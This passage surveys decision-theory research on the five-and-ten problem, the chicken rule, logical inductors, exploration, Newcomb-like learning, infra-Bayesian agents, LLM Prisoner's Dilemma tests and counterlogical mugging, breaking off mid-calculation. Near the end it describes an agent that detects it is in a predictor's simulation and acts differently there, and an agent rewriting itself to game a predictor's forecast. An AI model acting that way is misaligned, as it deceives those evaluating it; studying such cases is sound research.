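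Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when the search order makes an agent choose a worse act. The agents in this model have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given statement. For each act, the agent uses the oracle to go through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the act yields. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff.

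Suppose the agent starts by asking whether taking the $5 yields 5 and whether taking the $10 yields 0. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then PA also proves that taking it yields 0, since anything follows from a false condition. The agent then records 5 and 0 and takes the $5. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. PA can verify this from the program, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. If the agent had started by asking whether taking each bill yields 10, it would have taken the $10.

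This argument works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent asks its questions. Otherwise "there is a proof that the $10 yields 0" doesn't imply "the agent records 0", because the agent might ask about a yield of 10 first. Benson-Tilsen notes that if this step were always allowed, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### A little uncertainty

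Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem often remains even when an agent is uncertain of what it will do. They are replying to the common objection that no real agent can be certain of this, because its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same spurious reasoning about that 95%.

A small chance of hardware failure prevents division by zero, but it can give the agent absurd expectations. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it conditions on going right, it expects to be broken and to cause the other harm a broken robot might do. It concludes that going right would be terrible and keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better for a working robot.

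### The chicken rule

One standard repair is to stop the agent from proving its own choice in advance. Benson-Tilsen credits it to Vladimir Nesov, who also wrote the counterfactual mugging post. Vladimir Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where the agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that you won't take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a payoff that PA proves it yields.
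3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves first. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, which means that everything it proves is true, there is no such proof, and the agent never acts on the rule.

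The rule also prevents the spurious proof. Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields 0. PA also proves that taking it yields 10, so it would prove that the agent won't take the $10, which we have just seen it can't. The agent can therefore find only the correct payoffs, 5 and 10, and it takes the $10.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. The universe program runs A once to determine whether the opaque box is filled and again to determine the payout. PA can prove from this code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

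An agent can get much the same protection by looking for good outcomes first. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each act, whether PA proves that the act leads to it. The agent takes the first act for which there is such a proof, and moves on to the next-best outcome if there is none. Suppose PA proved that this agent wouldn't take the $5. PA would then also prove that taking the $5 yields 10, so an agent that checked the $5 first would take it, which again makes PA wrong. Some spurious proofs may remain, but only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

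This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to find the best act for a different program, which always returns "Low". The acts High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program never returns "Medium", so it proves that if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it wrongly recommends Medium.

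Benson-Tilsen proves that, in the model with lists of payoffs, the only order that guarantees the best act is to ask about the highest possible payoff first for every act. This is that model's counterpart of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own program would keep the rule.

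The chicken rule is also harder to apply when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The agent could take any act that it gives probability 0, but in one framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal. And in Troll Bridge, following the rule works against the agent.

### Prices for mathematical statements

A halting oracle can't exist, and an agent with limited computing power often has to act before it can prove what its actions will lead to. It therefore needs probabilities for statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to compute such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market.

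A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The market opens once a day, and a slow theorem-prover keeps publishing new theorems. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on all the prices so far. They must be efficient, which means that their computing time can grow from day to day, but only up to a limit that is polynomial in the number of days.

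A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. Each day, we calculate these gains and losses by valuing its shares in every way that simple logic allows, given the theorems published so far. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem-prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, it pays 50 cents each day for a share worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

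A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a weaker form of the traditional requirement that nobody should be able to make a Dutch book against a rational agent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Anyone who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against it, so only an agent that knew all of mathematics could meet the requirement. A logical inductor may lose some money to better-informed traders, but no efficient trader can keep winning money from it without limit.

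Traders' orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, buying and selling would not balance at any price. With smooth orders, there is always a price at which they balance.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such a market for PA. In the long run, its prices approach $1 for every theorem and $0 for every statement that PA refutes. The market also learns patterns long before the theorem-prover confirms them. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, for example, it learns to price the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7 at about 10 cents. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and its guarantees do little to limit how inaccurate its prices can be on any given day.

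A logical inductor's guarantees also don't cover logical counterfactuals, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason to hope that it would handle them sensibly, but they can't guarantee it. When a condition has probability 0, their definition gives every statement a probability of 1 given that condition, mainly for mathematical convenience. If "I take the $10" has probability 0, then "I get nothing" and "I get $10" both have probability 1 given that I take the $10.

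### The trader whose bets never settle

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent can keep taking the $5 even if its probabilities come from a logical inductor. The agent faces the problem every day. It uses the inductor's market prices to estimate what it will get if it takes each bill, and takes the one with the higher estimate.

Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. Each day, this trader spends all of it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are refunded if their condition turns out to be false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and less than that, perhaps nothing, if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about the $5 were correct, and those about the $10 are refunded because the agent didn't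 take it. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same every day.

The market still counts as a logical inductor, because no trader can make money by correcting the mistake. Anyone who bets that the $10 bill pays $10 also gets a refund. As with the spurious proof, the low estimate stops the agent from taking the $10, so nothing shows that the estimate is wrong.

Garrabrant's construction shows only that some logical inductors have this problem. One reader asked whether a single rich trader was representative, and suggested giving money to traders who bet that every act has some small probability. Another replied that logical inductors are too complicated to analyse in detail, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The suggestion also wouldn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, and merely expecting that it might is not enough.

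Another reply was that the agent could use proofs in this problem. If the market's prices had to respect simple logic and give proved statements probability 1, the agent would know that the $10 bill pays $10. But logical inductors are meant for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions will bring.

### Exploration

The usual fix for agents that learn is exploration, which means taking each act with some small probability ε to see what happens. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, and when it does, the contracts about the $10 settle and the rich trader loses money. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 on all but roughly a fraction ε of days.

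Demski and Garrabrant say that exploration lets an agent learn realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough and its model of the world is good enough to learn them. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat the games in which it explores as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary games. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. This makes exploration the equivalent, for agents that use probabilities, of the chicken rule.

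Exploring by occasionally taking the $5 does little harm, but an agent that makes many decisions may face some in which trying the wrong act even once would be a disaster. Exploration can also mislead the agent when a predictor is present, because the predictor may not foresee a random act as it would a deliberate one.

### The view from outside

People don't seem to need either repair. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and might even think, "I'd have to be blind." This absurd prediction does her no harm, because she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the $10 and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people must be choosing in some way we don't yet understand.

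The problem looks easy partly because we see it from outside, where its author has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. To find out what taking the $10 pays, we can replace A with a program that always returns 10 and see that the universe returns 10. We haven't supposed anything impossible, because that program does take the $10.

Benson-Tilsen points out that the agent could do the same by proving what the universe would pay other programs, instead of what it would pay if A itself did something else. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent must already know which parts of the universe to replace. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem runs A twice, once to fill the box and once to pay out. If the agent replaces only the second run, the contents of the box stay fixed and two-boxing looks better by $1,000, whereas one-boxing looks better if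 it replaces both. Benson-Tilsen keeps the riskier kind of proof, about A itself, because it comes closer to how an agent might recognize copies of itself that nobody has pointed out.

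## Can an agent learn from experience to take one box?

An agent that plays Newcomb's problem every day and records its earnings may learn to take one box, depending on how it experiments. One-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. But if the agent usually makes one choice and tries the other at random, its records can show that two-boxing pays more, even if habitual two-boxing leaves it with only $1,000 on most days.

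### Random trials and a predictor

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* demonstrates this with a variant of the five-and-ten problem. The agent again explores and relies on a logical inductor's prices, but it now gets a bonus in addition to the bill it takes. The bonus grows with the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5, and it can be much larger than either bill, so taking the $5 corresponds to one-boxing. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent and knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will do.

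Suppose the bonus is $1,000 times the predictor's probability, and the agent takes the bill it doesn't favour on a random 1% of days. Its daily earnings are then:

| Bill the agent favours | Predictor's probability of the $5 | Earnings if it takes the $5 | Earnings if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99% | $995 | $1,000 |
| $10 | 1% | $15 | $20 |

If the agent starts out favouring the $5, it finds that it earns $5 more on the days when it randomly takes the $10, so it switches to the $10. The predictor learns about the switch, and the bonus drops from $990 to $10. The agent still explores by randomly taking the $5 on some days, but it earns less on those days, so it never switches back. It ends up with about $20 a day when it could have had $995.

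The random trials mislead the agent because the predictor can't foresee them, so on any given day the bonus is the same whether or not the agent explores. Medical researchers assign treatments at random to break any link between the treatment and the patient's background. Here, the $5 is worth taking because of the link between the agent's usual choice and the forecast, and randomizing breaks that link.

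If the predictor could foresee the random trials, the agent would learn the opposite. Taking the $5 at random would then bring $1,005 and taking the $10 at random only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. Garrabrant describes the same difficulty in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent can't foresee its random defections, so defecting gets it a better result. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both do worse.

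Demski and Garrabrant give a less artificial example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it were sure of getting away with it. If the agent steals only in rare random trials, the interviewer may not foresee the thefts, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly, so the trials suggest that stealing is profitable. But if the agent made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy and wouldn't hire it.

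Exploration can also go wrong when the predictor is perfect. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing both full. Suppose the agent explores by doing something else whenever it is too sure of its choice. If it kept seeing both boxes full, it would become sure that it takes only one, and its exploration rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million-dollar box empty, so the agent sees that box full a limited number of times and always empty after that.

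### Choices that survive self-knowledge

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident that it will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that is confident of taking both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty and would rather have $1,000 than nothing. One-boxing is not, because an agent that is confident of taking only the opaque box expects it to be full, and taking both then looks better by $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, but learning agents often end up making ratifiable choices whether or not anyone intended it.

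Researchers have built versions of EDT and CDT from logical inductors. Both versions explore and learn from a long series of similar problems. The EDT version estimates what it will get given that it takes each act. The CDT version instead conditions on taking each act while exploring, which is supposed to remove correlations that aren't causal.

The EDT version fails a small Newcomb's problem in which taking one box costs the agent $1. The predictor fills the opaque box with $10 with probability p, where p is the logical inductor's own probability that the agent will take one box. The agent can look up p, so it learns to make these estimates:

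- One box: 10p − 1
- Both boxes: 10p

It therefore takes both boxes except when it is exploring, and p becomes small. An agent that reliably took one box would get close to $9. The EDT version gets less because it knows how likely it is to take one box, and given that probability, its actual choice is no further evidence about the forecast. The tickle defence relies on the same effect.

The CDT version fails XOR blackmail, where the letter arrives only if the agent either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. When the agent explores after receiving the letter, it finds termites exactly when it refuses to pay, so it concludes that paying prevents termites and learns to pay.

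How much the predictor knows seems to matter more than which theory the agent was supposed to follow. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, even when the agent explores, both versions appear to take one box and pay the blackmailer. If it knows only as much as the agent, both appear to take two boxes and refuse to pay.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. Many of these programs estimate the value of each act, move the estimate towards the reward they get each time they take the act, and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how such programs behave when rewards depend on the program's policy as well as on its acts.

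Bell and colleagues use driverless cars as an example. A company might test careful driving by having its car drive carefully on some days, chosen at random, and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. The test could show that fewer accidents make up for longer journeys. But if the company then sold many careful cars, drivers would learn that these cars rarely take risks and might cut in front of them. Journeys would take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers already bullying timid cars in this way.

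In their version of Newcomb's problem, the program takes one box with probability p, and the opaque box contains 10 with that same probability. The transparent box always contains 5. The average rewards are:

- When it takes one box: 10p
- When it takes both boxes: 10p + 5
- Over all its choices: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The last line is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But the program compares the first two lines, where taking both boxes looks better by 5 for every value of p.

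Bell and colleagues prove that this applies to more than one learning method. If a program settles on a policy, increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate, and ends up with accurate estimates for every act, then the policy must be ratifiable. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. The result requires accurate estimates even for acts the program has almost stopped taking, so the program normally has to keep exploring. A program that stopped exploring early could get stuck on one-boxing, because it would no longer try taking both boxes and so couldn't learn that doing so pays 5 more.

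In Death in Damascus, a program that almost always goes to the city with the higher estimated value never settles, because Death goes there too and the other city starts to look better. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Programs do better if they make their choices less random very gradually. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, simulated programs of this kind reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

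An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified reinforcement learning programs playing Newcomb's problem reach the solution with the highest expected utility, which people usually take to be one-boxing. The two results can both be right, because the predictors may work differently. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomize unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The program then usually finds a full box when it takes only one, so it can learn to one-box.

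A program could also learn this by comparing whole policies. It could take one box for a month and both boxes for another, long enough for the predictor to adjust, and compare its total earnings from each. In the five-and-ten variant, it would compare roughly $995 a day with $20. Bell and colleagues report that in most earlier studies, programs that assign values directly to policies learned the policy EDT would favour. Learning to predict each policy's reward could avoid the failures they describe, but they say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

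### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of hypotheses without assigning a probability to each one. It judges each policy by its worst result under any hypothesis in the set and chooses the policy whose worst result is best.

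The agent can still learn, because it updates each hypothesis when it observes something, and a hypothesis can contain ordinary probabilities. In the program that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each hypothesis gives a policy the value

λ × E(f) + b,

where E(f) is the expected return and λ is a weight. The number b records the value of possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out. An ordinary Bayesian update discards these, but keeping them helps the agent stick to the plan that looked best beforehand.

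One experiment shows both a benefit and a drawback of planning for the worst case. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like the levers on a pair of slot machines. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky.

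Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with either a correct or a badly wrong probability that the world was risky. They measured regret, which is how much less an agent is expected to earn than one that knows everything about its world. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm that currently looks best:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
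|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that started with the wrong probability but explored more did only slightly better, with a median regret of 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this failure without being told how common risky worlds were. When nearly all worlds were safe, however, its caution led to far more regret than the Bayesian agent had. The infra-Bayesian agent did better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but never better than the best Bayesian agent with a correct prior.

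The researchers' test on Newcomb's problem involved no learning. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is the best policy. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2.

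*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents this as an improvement on classical decision theories, but gives no results for rival agents on the problem and acknowledges that EDT also takes one box here. The agent takes one box because it evaluates policies and its model includes the forecast's dependence on the policy. The worst-case rule doesn't seem to be the reason, because an agent that knows the payoffs and the forecast's accuracy has no competing hypotheses to guard against. Aryal and colleagues therefore show that an agent can use a model in which the forecast depends on the policy, but not that it could learn one by playing.

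### Universal agents that predict themselves

A version of AIXI that also predicts its own acts might discover how those acts relate to a predictor's forecasts. The most direct version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, treats its acts and observations as a single sequence and looks for programs that could have generated all of it. Taking an act then gives more weight to the programs that assigned it a higher probability, so the agent reasons much as EDT recommends.

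This change can harm learning in the environment that only repeats the agent's last act. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of acts, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct repetitions falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule because its probability for the same series always stays above some fixed positive number. Joint AIXI can fail because its own acts can be too complicated for any program it considers to generate, so the true sequence may not be among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether rescaling the probabilities, which works for deterministic environments, also works for random ones.

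Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, tries a different repair, using a reflective oracle so that the agent's hypotheses cover its own behaviour. The usual guarantees about learning to predict then apply. The agent also never assigns probability 0 to any finite history, so it avoids dividing by zero when it considers an act it doesn't expect to take. Wyeth expects the agent's learning from its own acts to affect how it plays against copies of itself, but hasn't yet studied this.

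The new agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later acts, which can make it too cautious. Wyeth imagines an agent that wants to swim to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once in the water, so it may never jump in and never find out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself does almost as well as possible, but has since marked it as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of acts it doesn't take. An agent that underestimates the $10 bill has the same problem.

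Meulemans and colleagues propose a broader framework for agents that predict themselves. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and it assigns simpler universes a higher prior probability. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because a single description can cover much of both. An agent with this prior therefore starts out expecting its own behaviour to be informative about the rest of the world. This gives it a reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

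The researchers prove that if the true universe is among their agents' hypotheses, the agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs could still be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted differently, and the researchers need further conditions to guarantee an equilibrium based on the true similarities. An agent's actions are also evidence about the others only if the agent remains somewhat uncertain about what it will do. The EDT agent built from a logical inductor lost this kind of evidence when it learned its own policy.

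### Language models and their likenesses

Language models can answer questions about Newcomb's problem without having played it, because they have learned from human writing and further training. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about problems of this kind. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), these questions first revealed that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably, and Anthropic found the same tendency when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

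Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models act in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and gave it a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the other player makes decisions. They collected ten responses for each model at each score.

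When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given similarity scores, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of cases, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout.

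A simple calculation roughly predicts where the six models switch. Let b be the probability that the other player would change its choice if the model changed its own. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation earns the model 2b points on average, which is more than 1 when b is above one half. If both are cooperating, switching to defection earns b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b is above one half. When the researchers increased the benefit of cooperation, several models began cooperating at lower scores, as the calculation predicts. In their written reasoning, the models also refer mainly to their own gain and seldom to the players' total welfare.

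The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. The researchers told them which test the scores came from, such as scientific questions, moral dilemmas or random coin tosses, but this made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that scores based on coin tosses or die rolls were noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. An EDT agent should cooperate only if the score is evidence about what the other player will do, and a score based on coin tosses provides no such evidence.

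Kundu and colleagues also had models play each other using similarity scores calculated from their actual answers. The models earned an average of 1.73 points when the scores were based on moral questions, 1.43 when they were based on questions about Newcomb-like problems, and 1.02 when they were based on the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Answers to the academic questions differed so much that the models nearly always defected. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged their similarity themselves, they rated themselves much more alike and earned 1.62.

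## What changes in Counterlogical Mugging, where the coin is a digit of pi?

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. People who refuse to pay in the original problem usually accept that the coin could have landed heads, whereas a digit of pi could not have been different. The predictor tells the agent that it has just computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit.

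The stakes are the same as with the coin. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to think even more likely than odd, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950 to them. But the world in which the policy earns money now contains a contradiction. Nesov chose the example to attack the intuition that a coin "could" land either way while a mathematical truth couldn't. In his view, what "could" happen is whatever an agent considers while it decides, and an agent that hasn't calculated a digit can consider both the case where it is even and the case where it is odd.

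Nesov called the problem Logical Counterfactual Mugging. A later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gave the name Counterlogical Mugging to every version that uses a digit of a mathematical constant. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* also calls a logical counterfactual a "counterlogical".

The predictor's job also becomes harder. With a coin, it can run the agent's program with "tails" as the input and see whether the program pays. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Proofs don't help, because anything follows from a false condition, so PA proves both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses".

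### Surgery on the agent's program

Nesov explains the forecast using the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Since 5 is odd, the predictor may owe the agent $10,000, and it needs to know whether the agent would have paid on an even digit. Suppose the agent's program contains the following rule, where `pi_digit(n)` calculates the nth digit:

```
if is_odd(pi_digit(n)):
    pay $100
```

This agent pays only on odd digits, so it shouldn't get the reward. But if the predictor just runs the program with n = 10,001, the condition is true and the program pays. The run doesn't show what the program would do if the digit were even, because the digit is odd.

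The predictor instead performs what Nesov calls surgery. It finds the test for oddness inside the program and replaces it with the result the test would give for an even digit:

```
if false:
    pay $100
```

The altered program doesn't pay, so the predictor keeps its money. Nesov thinks we make the same kind of alteration when we imagine a coin landing differently. We take a mind that contains "heads", replace "heads" with "tails", and ask what that mind would do.

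One reader asked what would happen if the agent's program had a line that made it pay whenever it could prove a contradiction. Nesov replied that surgery doesn't create contradictions. The predictor replaces the calculation of the 10,000th digit with 7, rather than supposing that the calculation outputs 7, and the result is a valid program that differs from the original.

Surgery is easy to describe here because the test is on one line with a descriptive name. A coin toss enters a program as a single input, but the oddness of a digit is the result of a calculation that a programmer could have scattered through pages of machine code. Nesov's answer is that the question determines which part to change. Asking what the agent would do if the digit were even is asking about whatever in the agent works out that the digit is odd, so the predictor should change that.

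He also offers a way to approach the problem without altering the calculation, which is to treat the position of the digit as random. The predictor might have asked about position 10,000, where the digit is even, or position 10,001, where it is odd. To see what the agent would do with an even digit, the predictor changes n from 10,001 to 10,000 and lets the calculation run. Nothing impossible happens in this version, and the random choice of position replaces the coin toss. But this version answers a different question, because the agent no longer considers what would follow if one particular digit were different.

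### Telling the agent a false digit

The predictor could also feed the agent's program a false statement without changing the program. Dai pointed out in reply to Nesov that "what would you do if you were told that the digit is even?" has an objective answer. The predictor finds it by running the program with that message as input, just as it would with a coin.

This works well if the agent can't check the message. If it can, it has a better policy than either paying or refusing. It can calculate the digit for itself and pay only if the message turns out to be false. When the digit is odd, the simulated agent hears "even", finds that this is wrong, realizes that it must be in a simulation, and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. When the digit is even, the message is true and the agent keeps its $100. Surgery that replaced every calculation of the digit would defeat this trick:

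| What the agent does when told "even" | Digit is odd; predictor gives the simulation a false message | Digit is odd; predictor replaces every calculation of it | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $10,000 | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

So the best policy depends on how the predictor makes its forecast, which "the predictor works out what you would have done" leaves unspecified. Stipulating that the agent has verified the digit before it is asked to pay doesn't resolve this, because the forecast then concerns an agent that has correctly verified that an odd digit is even, and no run of the unaltered program matches that description.

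### Dai's objection

Dai thinks the incomplete problem statement is only part of the trouble. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if the predictor replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. If so, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if 0 were odd. If not, Nesov has to explain what makes a digit of pi different, given that the agent can work out both numbers.

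Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if 1 were even or if a digit of pi were different. The predictor's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on the details of the predictor's code. An agent that knew this code and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself in whatever way made the predictor compute a favourable answer, and the rewrite would differ from one predictor to another. Dai inferred that no decision theory is good enough if a good one must never give an agent a reason to replace it, even in problems like this one.

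Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. A coin toss reaches the agent as an observation, so we can point to where the information entered. The influence of a digit of pi is one step harder to trace, but still fairly easy, because most of what the agent knows doesn't depend on the digit. Whether 1 is even affects nearly everything the agent does with numbers. Changing that would take difficult and unintuitive surgery, but Nesov trusted that the idea extended that far. He conceded that the answer depends on how the predictor understands the question.

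One reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone multiplying on paper would write 8 in the last column and 3 in the next, and get 38. A computer working in binary could add 1101 to 11010 and get 100111, which is 39, without looking up 3 × 3. Nesov responded by asking, "Which 3*3?" He holds that the supposition makes sense only once we specify where a particular system stores the fact. The question then has an answer for each system and each choice of location. Much of Dai's point still stands, because two machines that always agree about real multiplication can give different answers to the counterfactual.

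In a program with a labelled pi subroutine, it is obvious where to make the edit, but a neural network has no such label. Another writer suggested that the predictor could draw the agent's mind as a causal graph and edit its knowledge of the digit along with everything downstream. A critic asked for a procedure that would do this to any mind, even one as simple as the early language model GPT-2, and nobody in the exchange had one.

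Attempts to define the counterfactual without pointing to a location have also had problems. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a record of discussions in 2013, describes scoring inconsistent mathematical theories by how nearly consistent they are. A theory's score is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and a statement's score is the highest score of any theory that contains it. This lets us rank false statements, but problems arise when the predictor has to evaluate a conditional about what the agent would do if a digit were different.

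Another proposal is to compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable. One may have a much shorter proof that follows the agent's reasoning without computing the digit, and the predictor could accept that statement. But if the digit's parity has a very short proof, both statements have short proofs for every agent, and an agent that would have paid could miss the reward. The proposal therefore works only if the digit's parity is much harder to prove than the agent's behaviour.

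### An agent that already knows the digit

The difficulty becomes more concrete for an agent that has many ways of calculating the digit. A universal inductor is a relative of the logical inductor that is given no theorems and assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. In *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant explains why a universal inductor conditioned on a long opening stretch of pi in binary will also be confident about much later digits. A short program can generate pi forever, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. The inductor gives simpler strings more probability, so it favours the real continuation even though nothing in its input identifies the string as pi.

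Garrabrant had hoped to use a universal inductor to build an agent that stayed uncertain about pi and could therefore apply UDT to it. He concluded that such an inductor models uncertainty about which mathematical theory one is in, and that this differs from uncertainty about what a calculation will output.

Now let such an agent face a mugging on a distant binary digit. If the digit is 1, the predictor gives it $2, provided that it would have paid $1 had the digit been 0. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks for the $1. Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is 1. Then:

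- Policy of paying: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- Policy of refusing: 0

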